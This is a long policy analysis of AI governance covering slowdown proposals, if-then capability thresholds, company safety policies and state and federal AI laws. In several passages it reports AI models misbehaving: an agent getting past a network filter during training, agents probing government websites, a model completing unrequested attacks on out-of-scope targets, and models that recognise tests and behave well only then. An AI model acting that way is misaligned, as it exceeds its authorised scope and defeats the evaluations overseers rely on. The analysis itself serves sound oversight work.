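Security is the hardest problem to address without heavy regulation. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes American AI companies as far from able to withstand theft by foreign states. Voluntary standards don't protect the models of a company that ignores them. Winter and Bullock suggest making compliance a condition of government grants and contracts, but this would influence only companies that want the money. Standards strict enough to stop a foreign intelligence service would probably restrict what researchers can access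 and slow their work. But if another state steals a model, the government can no longer control how people use it, so strict security standards may be among the most important measures for keeping options open, even though they are the most burdensome.

The "radical" part of the strategy is its budget. Winter and Bullock want governments to be willing to spend "an almost unlimited amount of money, effort, and political capital". They reason that even if a measure has a 95% chance of achieving nothing, the 5% chance of helping would justify its cost a thousand times over. That requires success to be worth 20,000 times what the measure costs. A $1 billion programme would have to produce $20 trillion in benefits, roughly a sixth of the world's annual economic output. A programme could be worth that much if it prevented a catastrophe, but not if it only slightly improved an agency's reports.

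Winter and Bullock also consider each measure on its own. The tenth billion spent will usually achieve less than the first, and ministers who use their influence on one bill have less for the next. This doesn't show that current spending is adequate. Britain gives its AI Security Institute about ten times the funding of its American counterpart, and Winter and Bullock think even that is far too little. They may be right that much more money is needed, but it doesn't follow that almost any amount is justified.

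### Will new powers invite their own use?

A government that acquires tools for regulating AI may start looking for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that elected politicians should supervise the agencies, and that officials cannot easily abuse reporting rules and testing.

The importance of this objection depends on how often a prepared government would overreact. Suppose there is a 10% chance that strict regulation will prove necessary. Regulating in time would then be worth 100, and regulating needlessly would cost 20. A prepared government that acts in 60% of the cases where it should, and in 10% of those where it shouldn't, gains on average

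$$0.1 \times 0.6 \times 100 - 0.9 \times 0.1 \times 20 = 4.2,$$

before counting the cost of preparation. If it acts needlessly 40% of the time, it loses 1.2. These figures assume that an unprepared government does nothing. The American restrictions of 2026 suggest that it may well act anyway, and in that case preparation could reduce the number of mistakes.

Critics can also object that the strategy weakens democracy, because an agency that can change rules quickly gives the public less chance to comment. Winter and Bullock accept that governments have to balance speed against public input. But they think an unprepared state is the greater threat, since it might respond to a sudden crisis by moving AI development into a secret national project.

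They take the abuse of power even more seriously and deliberately leave wider emergency powers out of their proposals. They cite a dispute in which the US Department of War appeared to use powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime against Anthropic, over the company's position in a contract negotiation. In a real emergency, a government might need those same powers to make a company change a dangerous model. As one protection, they suggest a law allowing officials to use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

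They rely on Congress and the White House for supervision, which is less convincing because the White House may be the source of the abuse. A reader of Bullock's article added that the Supreme Court had ended the Federal Trade Commission's political independence on 29 June 2026. The president can now fire its commissioners at will, which the reader thought would make it hard to build an expert staff there.

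The policy writer Dean Ball, and separately Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, have proposed that private regulators compete to oversee AI companies. Winter and Bullock like much of both proposals but note that each needs a competent government office to license the regulators. A group of companies could agree on excellent standards and still have no legal way to stop a member that broke them.

### Who decides that the time has come?

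Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate "when and if it becomes clear" that they need to. They don't say who would decide this, or on what evidence. Bullock admits that he can't promise everyone will agree on when AI has become dangerous enough to regulate for national security. Winter and Bullock mention rules that take effect when a stated condition is met, but they don't propose the conditions.

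The break-in at Hugging Face shows how hard it would be to agree. Bloomberg's editors saw fixable flaws in engineering and oversight. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) saw a warning that a more capable group of agents might take over much of the internet within six to twelve months, and he decided that AI companies had to slow down. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". They all had enough information about the attack but disagreed about what it implied for more capable systems, so better reporting would not have settled the disagreement.

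A government that followed all of Winter and Bullock's advice could observe a developing danger in great detail and still lack the power to stop it. They leave out new emergency powers, so a strict response would in many cases need a new statute, and they note that Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Amodei also describes political institutions as slow, comparing them in *Policy on the AI Exponential* to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello.

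### Preparing for crises without ranking them

Governments usually prepare for emergencies by ranking them by likelihood and damage. Influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not allow for people without symptoms spreading COVID-19. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method already familiar in defence planning. Planners imagine a wide variety of crises and work out what a government would have to be able to do in each.

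They drew up scenarios in four groups: loss of control over AI, dangerous concentrations of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. They chose the scenarios for variety, combining opposites such as intended and unintended harm, and assigned no probabilities. They also listed 65 abilities a government might need, such as mobilising its institutions or containing a model that people are already using. For each ability in each scenario, raters judge whether it would be relevant, whether a competent government could improvise it in time, and whether anything could replace it. The raters then score how well the ability would work and how much harm it would do to others.

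The team has tried the method on only 13 of the 65 abilities, with at most two ratings of each. Twelve of the 13 generally needed preparation in advance. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules it tried. The ranking changed when the team counted only actions that would decide the outcome of a crisis. Mobilising institutions then qualified in 4% of scenarios, and containing a deployed model in 32%.

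Some loss-of-control scenarios needed as many as 12 of the 13 abilities, with no substitute for any of them. If a government had an independent 90% chance of having each one ready, it would have only a 28% chance of having all 12, so a few good agencies may not be enough.

Governments could adopt the method's cheapest recommendations now. Mengesha and colleagues recommend that governments name a lead institution for each kind of crisis and check their working contacts with AI companies and allied regulators before a crisis occurs. Both steps make sense whether a serious crisis is one year away or thirty.

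But planners who refuse to estimate probabilities still weight some dangers more than others by choosing which scenarios to include. If a team added ten cyberattacks to the list, abilities useful against hacking would rise in the ranking even though nothing in the world had changed. Twelve of the fifteen scenarios in an older American exercise involved terrorism, and its list of abilities was also skewed toward terrorism. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge this problem and say that most of their own scenarios fit rapid AI progress better than slow progress. They also don't say when a government should act, so their method adds to radical optionality without filling its main gap.

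### Does the option to slow down exist?

In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the American government to support an international effort to build technical and legal tools for slowing automated AI development. The tools would need to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time, Fortune reported. A person can support this without wanting a slowdown now. The signatories worried that a government might decide to slow AI down and have no reliable way to do so.

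The AI Futures Project thinks the American government could already make its own companies slow down, with almost no preparation. The crudest way is to order them to use all their computing power to serve customers, which leaves none for training new models. Its researchers suggest three more refined rules:

- Companies must spend at least 70% of their computing power on outside customers and 25% on safety research that they publish, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
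- Companies may use AI in their own research only if they finished training it at least nine months earlier.
- Companies must keep the risk of an existential catastrophe below a set level, such as 1% a month, as judged by independent assessors.

The limit of 1% a month is far looser than it sounds. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 42%. The researchers defend such a figure only as better than their example of an unrestricted race, in which assessors put the risk at 75%. They acknowledge that American aviation rules allow only one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

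The United States has a blunt way to slow AI development, but no precise or international one. The AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, which limits how long a slowdown by one country could last. Some of its researchers think slowing down aggressively now would clearly help, while others expect little or no benefit yet. They all want the government to try a mild slowdown so that officials learn how to run a stronger one.

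Amodei's September essay went further than the letter by arguing that companies should start slowing down. He wrote that pausing made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and thinks one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. Under his three-step plan, independent evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, and democratic governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones.

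Evaluators inside the companies would show a government what developers are doing, which would be useful even if it never slowed development. The other two steps depend on politics. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the essay, but the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called it an attempt to hold back China and preserve American dominance. Critics had some grounds for that reading, since Amodei also backed restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

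In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, speed limits on self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier, but he called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in December, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that companies could satisfy such requirements on paper without becoming much safer. He also wrote that AI companies had let evaluators in but had not given them all the access they had been promised, partly to protect trade secrets. If that is right, evaluator access is less complete than Amodei's account suggests, and the other measures rely on it for verification.

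### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario published in July 2026. The researchers call it "Plan A" and describe it as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030.

Daniel Kokotajlo explained the plan in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The two countries would ban the rapid feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI. Developers would publish their training methods so that outsiders could study them and look for dangerous practices. Several companies and countries would reach similar abilities, which would keep any one of them from dominating. Each side would also be able to destroy the data centres the other had built since the agreement, and some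 of these would be in third countries so that an attack on them need not start a war.

Verification might be affordable. About 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to each other. The first monitoring equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new centre. But counting chips is easier than judging what people do with them, and inspectors would still have to decide whether an odd reading was an accounting error or a secret project.

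The right to destroy data centres addresses a problem that Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* examines. Computing power keeps accumulating during a long pause, and if that makes the pause unsafe to end, governments have lost one of their options. If the agreement collapsed after a long pause, a secret project might reach superintelligence within a week, and each side would be tempted to move first. Kokotajlo says a renewed race might have ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. If research sped up in proportion, a year of progress would take about five weeks with ten times the computing power, or less than four days with a hundred times.

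The AI Futures Project puts the chance that governments adopt something like Plan A at 5–20%. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe even if they do. One reader of the announcement doubted that the plan was politically realistic, arguing that a government that came to believe in superintelligence would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to leave them in private hands and negotiate with China.

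### Why not prohibit superintelligence now?

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support for doing so. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of neural networks, were among the signatories. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called for a worldwide halt to research that leads to superintelligence.

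Supporters of a ban can also argue that it keeps options open, since people may be unable to get rid of superintelligence once it exists. The statement's conditions would in principle let the ban end, but experts who can't agree on whether language models will lead to AGI may take a very long time to agree that superintelligence is safe, so a temporary ban could become permanent.

A ban on superintelligence would also be hard to enforce directly, because regulators cannot test whether the next training run will produce it. The ban would have to cover something that comes earlier, such as large training runs or automated AI research. A ban on large training runs would also stop useful systems that were never going to become superintelligent, so people who think superintelligence is impossible would lose a good deal from it, though they would lose nothing from a ban on superintelligence itself.

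Supporters of pacing and supporters of prohibition disagree most about the value of time spent with very capable AI. The AI Futures Project would rather slow down late than early, because more capable systems could help researchers make AI safe. A supporter of prohibition can answer that those systems are also the most likely to deceive the researchers. Amodei believes people can build AI safely and promises that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes this, or why Anthropic would notice if it were false. He also asks whether Amodei would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. Amodei's fear of authoritarian states is a reason to oppose only a pause that leaves some of them out.

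### What Plan A would cost if progress proved slow

The AI Futures Project designed its proposals for a world in which AI soon automates AI research. If progress is slower, some of them would be nearly harmless, but others would be serious mistakes.

| Proposal | What happens if progress is slow |
|---|---|
| Monitoring equipment | Adds $10–100 million to a $10 billion data centre |
| Ban on rapid self-improvement | Forbids something that nobody can do |
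| Nine-month delay before companies use a model in research | Slows research a little |
| Fixed limits on computing power for research | Hold back the search for better methods |
| Publication of all research | Companies lose trade secrets and have less reason to invest |
| Data centres that a rival can destroy | Each country accepts a lasting weakness for little benefit |

The nine-month delay has a larger effect when AI progress is faster. If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every seven months, a nine-month-old model can handle tasks about 41% as long as the newest one can. If it doubles every three years, the figure is 84%. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that people who doubt rapid self-improvement may accept the rule because they expect it to have little effect.

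Fixed limits on computing power, by contrast, would hold back research if LeCun is right that general intelligence needs a new architecture. Developers would have to try many designs, and a rule that left them 5% of their computing power would make that much harder. In that case, the limit would delay medical and economic benefits to prevent an intelligence explosion that would not have happened anyway.

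The AI Futures Project proposes that officials measure AI's abilities and adjust the limits on it, so a government could loosen them if progress proved slow. But the limits also slow progress, so after five years of disappointing results, officials might not know whether the rules were holding back a dangerous technology or it had stalled by itself. Countries outside the agreement could provide a comparison, though a more successful agreement would leave fewer of them.

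## Can rules be written to tighten or relax as evidence arrives?

A government that has prepared to regulate AI still has to decide when to start restricting it and when to stop. It can leave those decisions to whoever is in office at the time, or it can write the conditions into the rule itself, so that one finding brings stricter duties into force and another lifts them. Such a condition, called a trigger, has to be observable, and lawmakers or companies have to set it in advance.

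### The parts of an if-then rule

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) is Holden Karnofsky's primer on an idea he worked on with METR in 2023. An if-then commitment takes the form "if an AI model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place". If the safeguards aren't ready, the developer delays deployment or development until they are.

Karnofsky's main example is a model that could advise a malicious person on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. A model reaches his threshold if it would give a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%, to someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend. The developer may then offer the model only in a form that reliably keeps even determined users from getting such advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to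 steal it. A developer that can't do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Nobody can run the ideal test, in which novices try to build a weapon with and without the model's help. Researchers can ask volunteers to do comparable laboratory work with harmless material, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests are therefore sets of questions that are easier than the real task. A model that does badly on them is probably far from the threshold, but one that does well may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky recommends introducing the safeguards early, when tests suggest the capability is near.

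The size of the buffer depends on how often developers test. If an ability doubles every seven months, it grows by about 80% between tests that are six months apart. If it doubles every four months, it nearly triples. According to its log of policy revisions (2026), Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024 to avoid rushed work. It also admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the sixfold margin in scale that its policy called for.

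The rule also needs someone to check that developers run the tests properly and respond as they promised. Karnofsky did not expect voluntary commitments to stop companies from racing towards large profits. He thought success would depend on qualified outside auditors and, eventually, on regulation. He hoped governments could begin to base laws on tested commitments in about two years, or around late 2026.

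### An observation in place of a forecast

The Carnegie Endowment primer presents if-then rules as a compromise between people who think a dangerous capability is imminent and people who think it may never come. An invented example shows why both might accept such a rule. If strict safeguards cost 5 a year and testing costs 0.1 a year, imposing the safeguards today would cost 100 over twenty years. Under an if-then rule, someone who expects the capability in three years expects to pay 2 for testing and 85 for safeguards over the same period. Someone who thinks it is more than twenty years away expects to pay only the 2 for testing.

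Two experts who disagree about when a capability will appear still have to agree on what should happen if it does. They may disagree about that too, though less than they do about timing. Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun, who disagree about regulation, would probably write very different responses into the rule.

The forecast also returns if the test is unreliable. Suppose a test flags 80% of dangerous models and also flags 10% of safe ones. If $p$ is someone's estimate of the danger before the test, a positive result should raise it to

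$$\frac{0.8p}{0.8p+0.1(1-p)}.$$

| Estimate before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 89% | 18% |

A sceptic and a pessimist can therefore see the same result and still disagree about whether the model is dangerous. If a rule fixes the response in advance, they don't have to settle that disagreement when the result arrives. But the sceptic, who thinks the result is probably a false alarm, will want the rule changed, and whether it stays in place depends on who has the power to change it.

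### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic published the first company policy of this kind in September 2023. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The clearest example of a company trigger working as intended came in May 2025, when Anthropic decided that it could no longer make a good case that its newest model was below the threshold for helping with chemical and biological weapons. It then brought in the safeguards it had promised, known as ASL-3, which include filters on dangerous requests and tighter security.

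On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy and dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such studies take so long that stronger models are on sale before they finish. The company added that it could not meet some of the higher safety levels alone, and that the political climate had turned against regulation.

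Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the revision, gave his own reasons in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious risk but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments. A company may be unable to show that a model is safe long before it can show that the model is dangerous, and he expects Anthropic to remain in that position for a long time. A company that paused alone at that stage might only appear to be raising a false alarm.

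According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic also argued that it had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because doing so would have required very costly safeguards or a pause.

A small model shows how strong that reason can be. Let $q$ be the company's own estimate of the chance that its model has crossed the threshold, and let declaring this cost the company $K$. If it stays silent about a model that has crossed, outsiders find out with probability $d$, which costs it $F$. A company that cares only about its costs will declare if

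$$q > \frac{K}{dF}.$$

With $K=40$ and $F=100$, the company never declares, even when it is certain, if outsiders would find out only 10% of the time. If they would find out half the time, it declares when it is more than 80% sure. Cutting the cost of the response from 40 to 5 lowers that figure to 10%. Better checking and a mild first response therefore both help. The company has the strongest reason not to declare when the only response to crossing the threshold is a pause.

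The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic keeps the ASL-3 safeguards and promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months. For the most dangerous capabilities, it recommends that every developer make a strong argument that its systems won't cause a catastrophe, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, because a pause would have been a credible signal of danger. They came to prefer an honest policy to a pledge that the company was unlikely to keep. They still object that Anthropic sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

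Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reported that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. One commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing under some condition if it can change the commitment at any time. Karnofsky answered that the policy had always been open to revision, and that a voluntary pause by one company was never its main aim. An older version did contain a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without similar ones. But Karnofsky accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

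The critics are right that outsiders could rely on very little. Karnofsky's point about rivals is also good, and it is a reason not to let any single company control the threshold.

Two episodes in the revision log show the difficulty. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating the work of an entry-level researcher, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later the new policy replaced that threshold with a much higher one. On 26 May the company revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, and two weeks later it judged that its model Mythos 5 was below the revised threshold.

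Anthropic says the May revision matches the threat better, and an adaptable rule should allow a bad definition to be replaced. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, was the fifth version in under five months. It defines the research threshold much more fully than the February text did. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly in large part because of automation.

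Yet when a company changes a threshold shortly before testing its own model against it, outsiders can't tell whether the company is correcting a mistake or suiting itself. A regulator could reduce that suspicion by applying each new threshold only to models whose training starts after the change, or by requiring a second body to approve the change. Anthropic took a small step in this direction in April, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to approve its outside reviewers.

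People can also shift a threshold without rewriting it, by getting used to what AI does. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* considers what triggers a cautious person would have written in 2020, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to share its developers' aims. The essay argues that models have now done or nearly done such things, so companies should pause, as their earlier selves would have wanted. This is a useful check on complacency, but it assumes that the imagined triggers were good ones. A vague phrase such as "looks deceptive" could apply to a harmless chatbot as well as to a dangerous agent.

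### What OpenAI did at its highest level

OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" under its own policy, the Preparedness Framework. In the version that the Carnegie Endowment primer describes, OpenAI would have had to stop developing a model that was still rated Critical with safeguards in place. OpenAI rewrote the framework in April 2025, and the new version asks for safeguards while a Critical model is being developed as well as before its release.

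The levels came into use quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI launched its first model treated as High for cyber risk. On 7 August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stronger controls. On 1 September it rated the model Critical, according to the company's post *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later it began releasing a version of Astra that refuses advanced hacking requests, and limited the full abilities to a small group of testers.

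The release may still have complied with OpenAI's rule, if the safeguards reduced the risk enough, but outsiders had little chance to judge that beforehand. On 28 September The Next Web reported UK AI Security Institute tests of an early version of Astra with its cyber filters switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model completed an attack nobody had asked for, on targets outside its task. The public didn't learn how much depended on the filters and other controls until more than three weeks after the release began.

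Most of the strongest responses of 2026 had nothing to do with a capability threshold.

| Response | What it followed | Fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI limits access to Astra's hacking abilities | Astra's Critical rating | The level and the need for safeguards were; the terms of access apparently weren't |
| OpenAI pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August | The attack on Hugging Face | Apparently not |
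| Anthropic halts outside cyber evaluations and pauses some riskier training for several weeks | Breaches during its own evaluations | Apparently not |
| OpenAI pauses other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools in September | An agent gets past a network filter during training | Apparently not |
| OpenAI shelves the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests in which the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope | Apparently not |

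Companies did pause, a few months after Anthropic had dropped its promise to do so. They were responding to misbehaviour that had already happened. The 2023 policies focused on what a model could do and paid less attention to what it might do unasked during training or testing.

Improvising let the companies respond to events that no policy covered, but it left outsiders unsure which events had prompted the response. In its own report, OpenAI attributed the September pause to the agent that got past the filter, while the Associated Press linked it to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, a condition only OpenAI can check. Axios reported in August that the company would also rewrite its safety rules.

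A regulator could turn some of these improvised steps into triggers. For example, if an agent reached an outside system without permission, the developer would have to stop that training run until an independent investigator found the cause. This trigger is easier to observe than a capability, because the event either happened or didn't. But it takes effect only after a failure, so it suits failures that people survive.

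### When the measure goes stale

Lawmakers usually can't just write "dangerous" into a statute, so they regulate something that tends to accompany danger and is easier to measure. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, an article by Winter and Bullock, describes how, when such a proxy stops serving the rule's purpose, the rule can cover things it was never meant to cover, miss the things it was meant for, or both.

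In 1991, American export controls restricted computers that could perform more than 195 million theoretical operations per second. Ordinary computers soon reached that speed, and the government had raised the limit six times by the end of 2000, when it was 436 times the original figure. By then buyers could link unrestricted computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so no limit on single machines could work, but the government kept the measure until 2006.

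AI developers have a similar effect on any threshold based on training costs. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a simple image classifier to 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5. That rate may not apply to leading language models, which are a different kind of system. But even if the computation needed for a given ability only halved every year, a model that takes $10^{26}$ operations to train today would take a tenth as many in a little over three years. Cheaper computing would also push many unremarkable models over the threshold.

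Winter and Bullock give California's SB 1047 as a recent case. The bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, one of the best reasoning models of its day. DeepSeek had apparently spent less than $6 million on the final training run of the underlying model. If the bill had become law, California would have needed a new statute to lower the cost threshold. Earlier drafts had let an agency define which models were covered, and Winter and Bullock think legislators added the fixed sum to reassure small companies.

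The case is slightly weaker than it looks, because the $6 million excludes the research and failed experiments before the final run, and a model can be impressive without being able to cause a catastrophe. But it does show that a proxy can become outdated within months, much faster than most legislatures act.

Testing what a model can do avoids this problem but creates others. METR's present tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so regulators using them could not tell whether a model had reached a 40-hour trigger. Lawmakers should therefore specify what happens when a test can no longer measure the capability a rule depends on. Applying the stricter duty by default would give developers a reason to pay for a better test, whereas they would otherwise have a reason to keep using the old one.

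Models that recognise tests are a harder problem, because the test still produces results, but they may be wrong. In the earlier example, the test flagged 80% of dangerous models. If a dangerous model recognises 60% of tests and behaves well in all of those, the test flags only 32%. A clean result then lowers an initial estimate of 5% that the model is dangerous to 3.8%, instead of 1.2%.

*Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that replacing each failed test with a better one treats every failure as a local technical fault. Measures degrade because people optimise for them, so regulators need ways to notice when their own measures have started to fail. One inexpensive way is to compare test results with what happens in use. If incident reports keep coming in about models that passed a test, the test has lost its value.

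Computation still has one advantage over tests of ability, because a developer knows roughly how much it will use before training starts. Test results come later, when the model already exists and someone might steal it. A law can use both by requiring a developer that crosses a computing threshold to run tests, then basing the required safeguards on the results.

### What the laws allow officials to change

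The frontier AI laws now on the books rely mostly on computation and company size.

| | Trigger | Who may change it | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | More than $10^{25}$ operations in training creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | The European Commission | Parliament and the Council get three months to object, or six if they extend the period |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | More than $10^{26}$ operations; the heavier duties also need annual revenue above $500 million | The legislature | As long as a new statute takes |
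| New York's RAISE Act (in force from January 2027) | Much the same as California's | The legislature, though a new state office will oversee companies | As long as a new statute takes |
| White House Accord (2026) | No capability threshold reported | The companies and the White House | At once, since nobody can enforce it |

The European law is the most adaptable. The Commission can raise or lower the threshold through a delegated act, which is secondary law that needs no new vote unless Parliament or the Council objects. It can also designate a model below the threshold if other signs, such as its number of business users, suggest that it is as capable as models above it. A developer whose model crosses the threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk, and a company whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months.

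Other parts of the Act are rigid. Winter and Bullock note that it regulates models, and that officials can't switch to regulating the companies that make them. Under this approach, it is often unclear whether someone who modifies an existing model has made a new one and taken on separate duties for it.

Legislators have also used their power to relax the Act. Its duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, were due to start on 2 August 2026. The National Law Review reported that an amending law took effect on 27 July and moved the duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The Commission had first proposed an if-then rule, under which the duties would begin once technical standards were ready, with those two dates as the latest possible. The final law sets fixed dates instead, which gives companies certainty but means that the duties won't start sooner if the standards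 are ready early. The delay did not cover the duties on the most capable general-purpose models.

Under California's SB 53, a state department must recommend updates to the law's definitions every year from 2027, but only the legislature can adopt them. The law also requires large developers to publish a safety framework, including the thresholds they use, and to follow it. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

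This partly answers the commenter who said that a revisable commitment is no commitment. California can fine a company for ignoring its framework while that framework is in force, but the company can still weaken the framework if it publicly explains why. Anthropic meets these legal duties through a separate compliance document, so dropping the pause from its voluntary policy did not by itself change its legal obligations.

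These laws make companies assess and report risks, and the European law also requires them to reduce those risks. None of the laws automatically requires a developer to stop when its AI gains a more dangerous capability.

The White House Accord is weaker still. The Associated Press reported that six companies signed the voluntary agreement on 29 September. Its outside auditors could produce useful evidence, but a company that disliked the findings could leave, and no official could force it to act on them.

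Officials can move quickly when a law lets them. In October 2022 the American government restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, and the chip company Nvidia redesigned its products to fall just outside the limits. The Commerce Department closed the gap with a revised rule that took effect in less than a week, but it didn't issue that rule until a year after the original restrictions. By comparison, OpenAI went from its first High-rated launch to its first Critical rating in seven months.

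### Rules that expire

A sunset clause makes a law lapse on a set date unless legislators renew it. Its supporters need a majority to keep it, whereas opponents of an ordinary law need a majority to repeal it. An AI rule with a sunset clause would therefore disappear if legislators did nothing, whether the rule was good or bad. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats lapsed for several weeks in late 2025, during a government shutdown that had little to do with the law's merits.

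Whether an expiry date helps depends on which mistake would be worse. Suppose there is a chance $g$ that the rule is still needed when the date comes, and that when a rule needs renewing or repealing, legislators do so 70% of the time. Losing a needed rule does 100 units of harm, and keeping a needless one does 20. The expected harm is $30g$ with an expiry date and $6(1-g)$ without one, so the date is worthwhile only if $g$ is below about 17%. If the two harms are swapped, it is worthwhile whenever $g$ is below about 83%.

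An expiry date suits a strict limit on AI development better than it suits a duty to report incidents, because the limit would be very costly if the danger never appeared. Legislators can also let a numerical threshold expire while the duty attached to it remains. For instance, a computing threshold could expire every two years, and an agency would have to review the evidence and set a new one. If the agency missed the deadline, the old threshold would stay in force until it acted, so companies would never be without a rule.

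The EU has a gentler version. The Commission received its power to amend the AI Act for five years from August 2024, and it must report on its use of that power before the period ends. The power then renews automatically unless Parliament or the Council objects. This prevents an accidental lapse, but it also makes the review easier to skip. *The Governance Misspecification Problem* reports that American agencies often treat periodic reviews of their rules as a formality.

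### Should Congress override the states?

A federal law can pre-empt, or displace, state laws on the same subject. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order can't itself repeal those laws, but Congress could pre-empt SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 with one statute.

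Companies reasonably complain about conflicting state rules. If ten states define a frontier model in ten ways, a developer has to track all ten definitions, and the strictest may end up applying nationwide even though the country never voted for it. A single federal standard would be simpler and would also cover states that have no rules.

The case against overriding the states now is mainly about timing. Congress can still pre-empt state laws next year if it leaves them alone this year, but if it pre-empts them now and then fails to agree on a replacement, the states will have lost their power to act. Restoring that power would take another federal statute, which usually needs 60 votes in the Senate and a president willing to sign it. Companies that had benefited from the gap would have good reason to oppose it. State laws can become entrenched too, but Congress can override them much more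 easily than a state can undo a federal statute.

Pre-emption would also end a useful comparison between New York's law and California's. New York's takes effect a year later, and the two set different deadlines for reporting incidents. If both laws last long enough to produce evidence, and one state receives reports that the other misses, federal legislators will learn something about which design works.

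Congress could avoid most of the danger by making pre-emption conditional. Federal law would suspend state reporting duties only while a federal reporting duty was in force. California's SB 53 already does something similar by letting the state's emergency services office accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule. Anyone could check whether this condition was met, which is not true of a condition based on a model's ability to help build a weapon.

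## Which policies hold up whichever forecast proves right?

Legislators writing a rule with triggers must still choose what it requires before any trigger fires. Robust decision-making is a method for making that choice without first agreeing on a forecast. RAND researchers Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and Steven Bankes set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003), and planners have since used it for problems such as the Colorado River basin's water supply.

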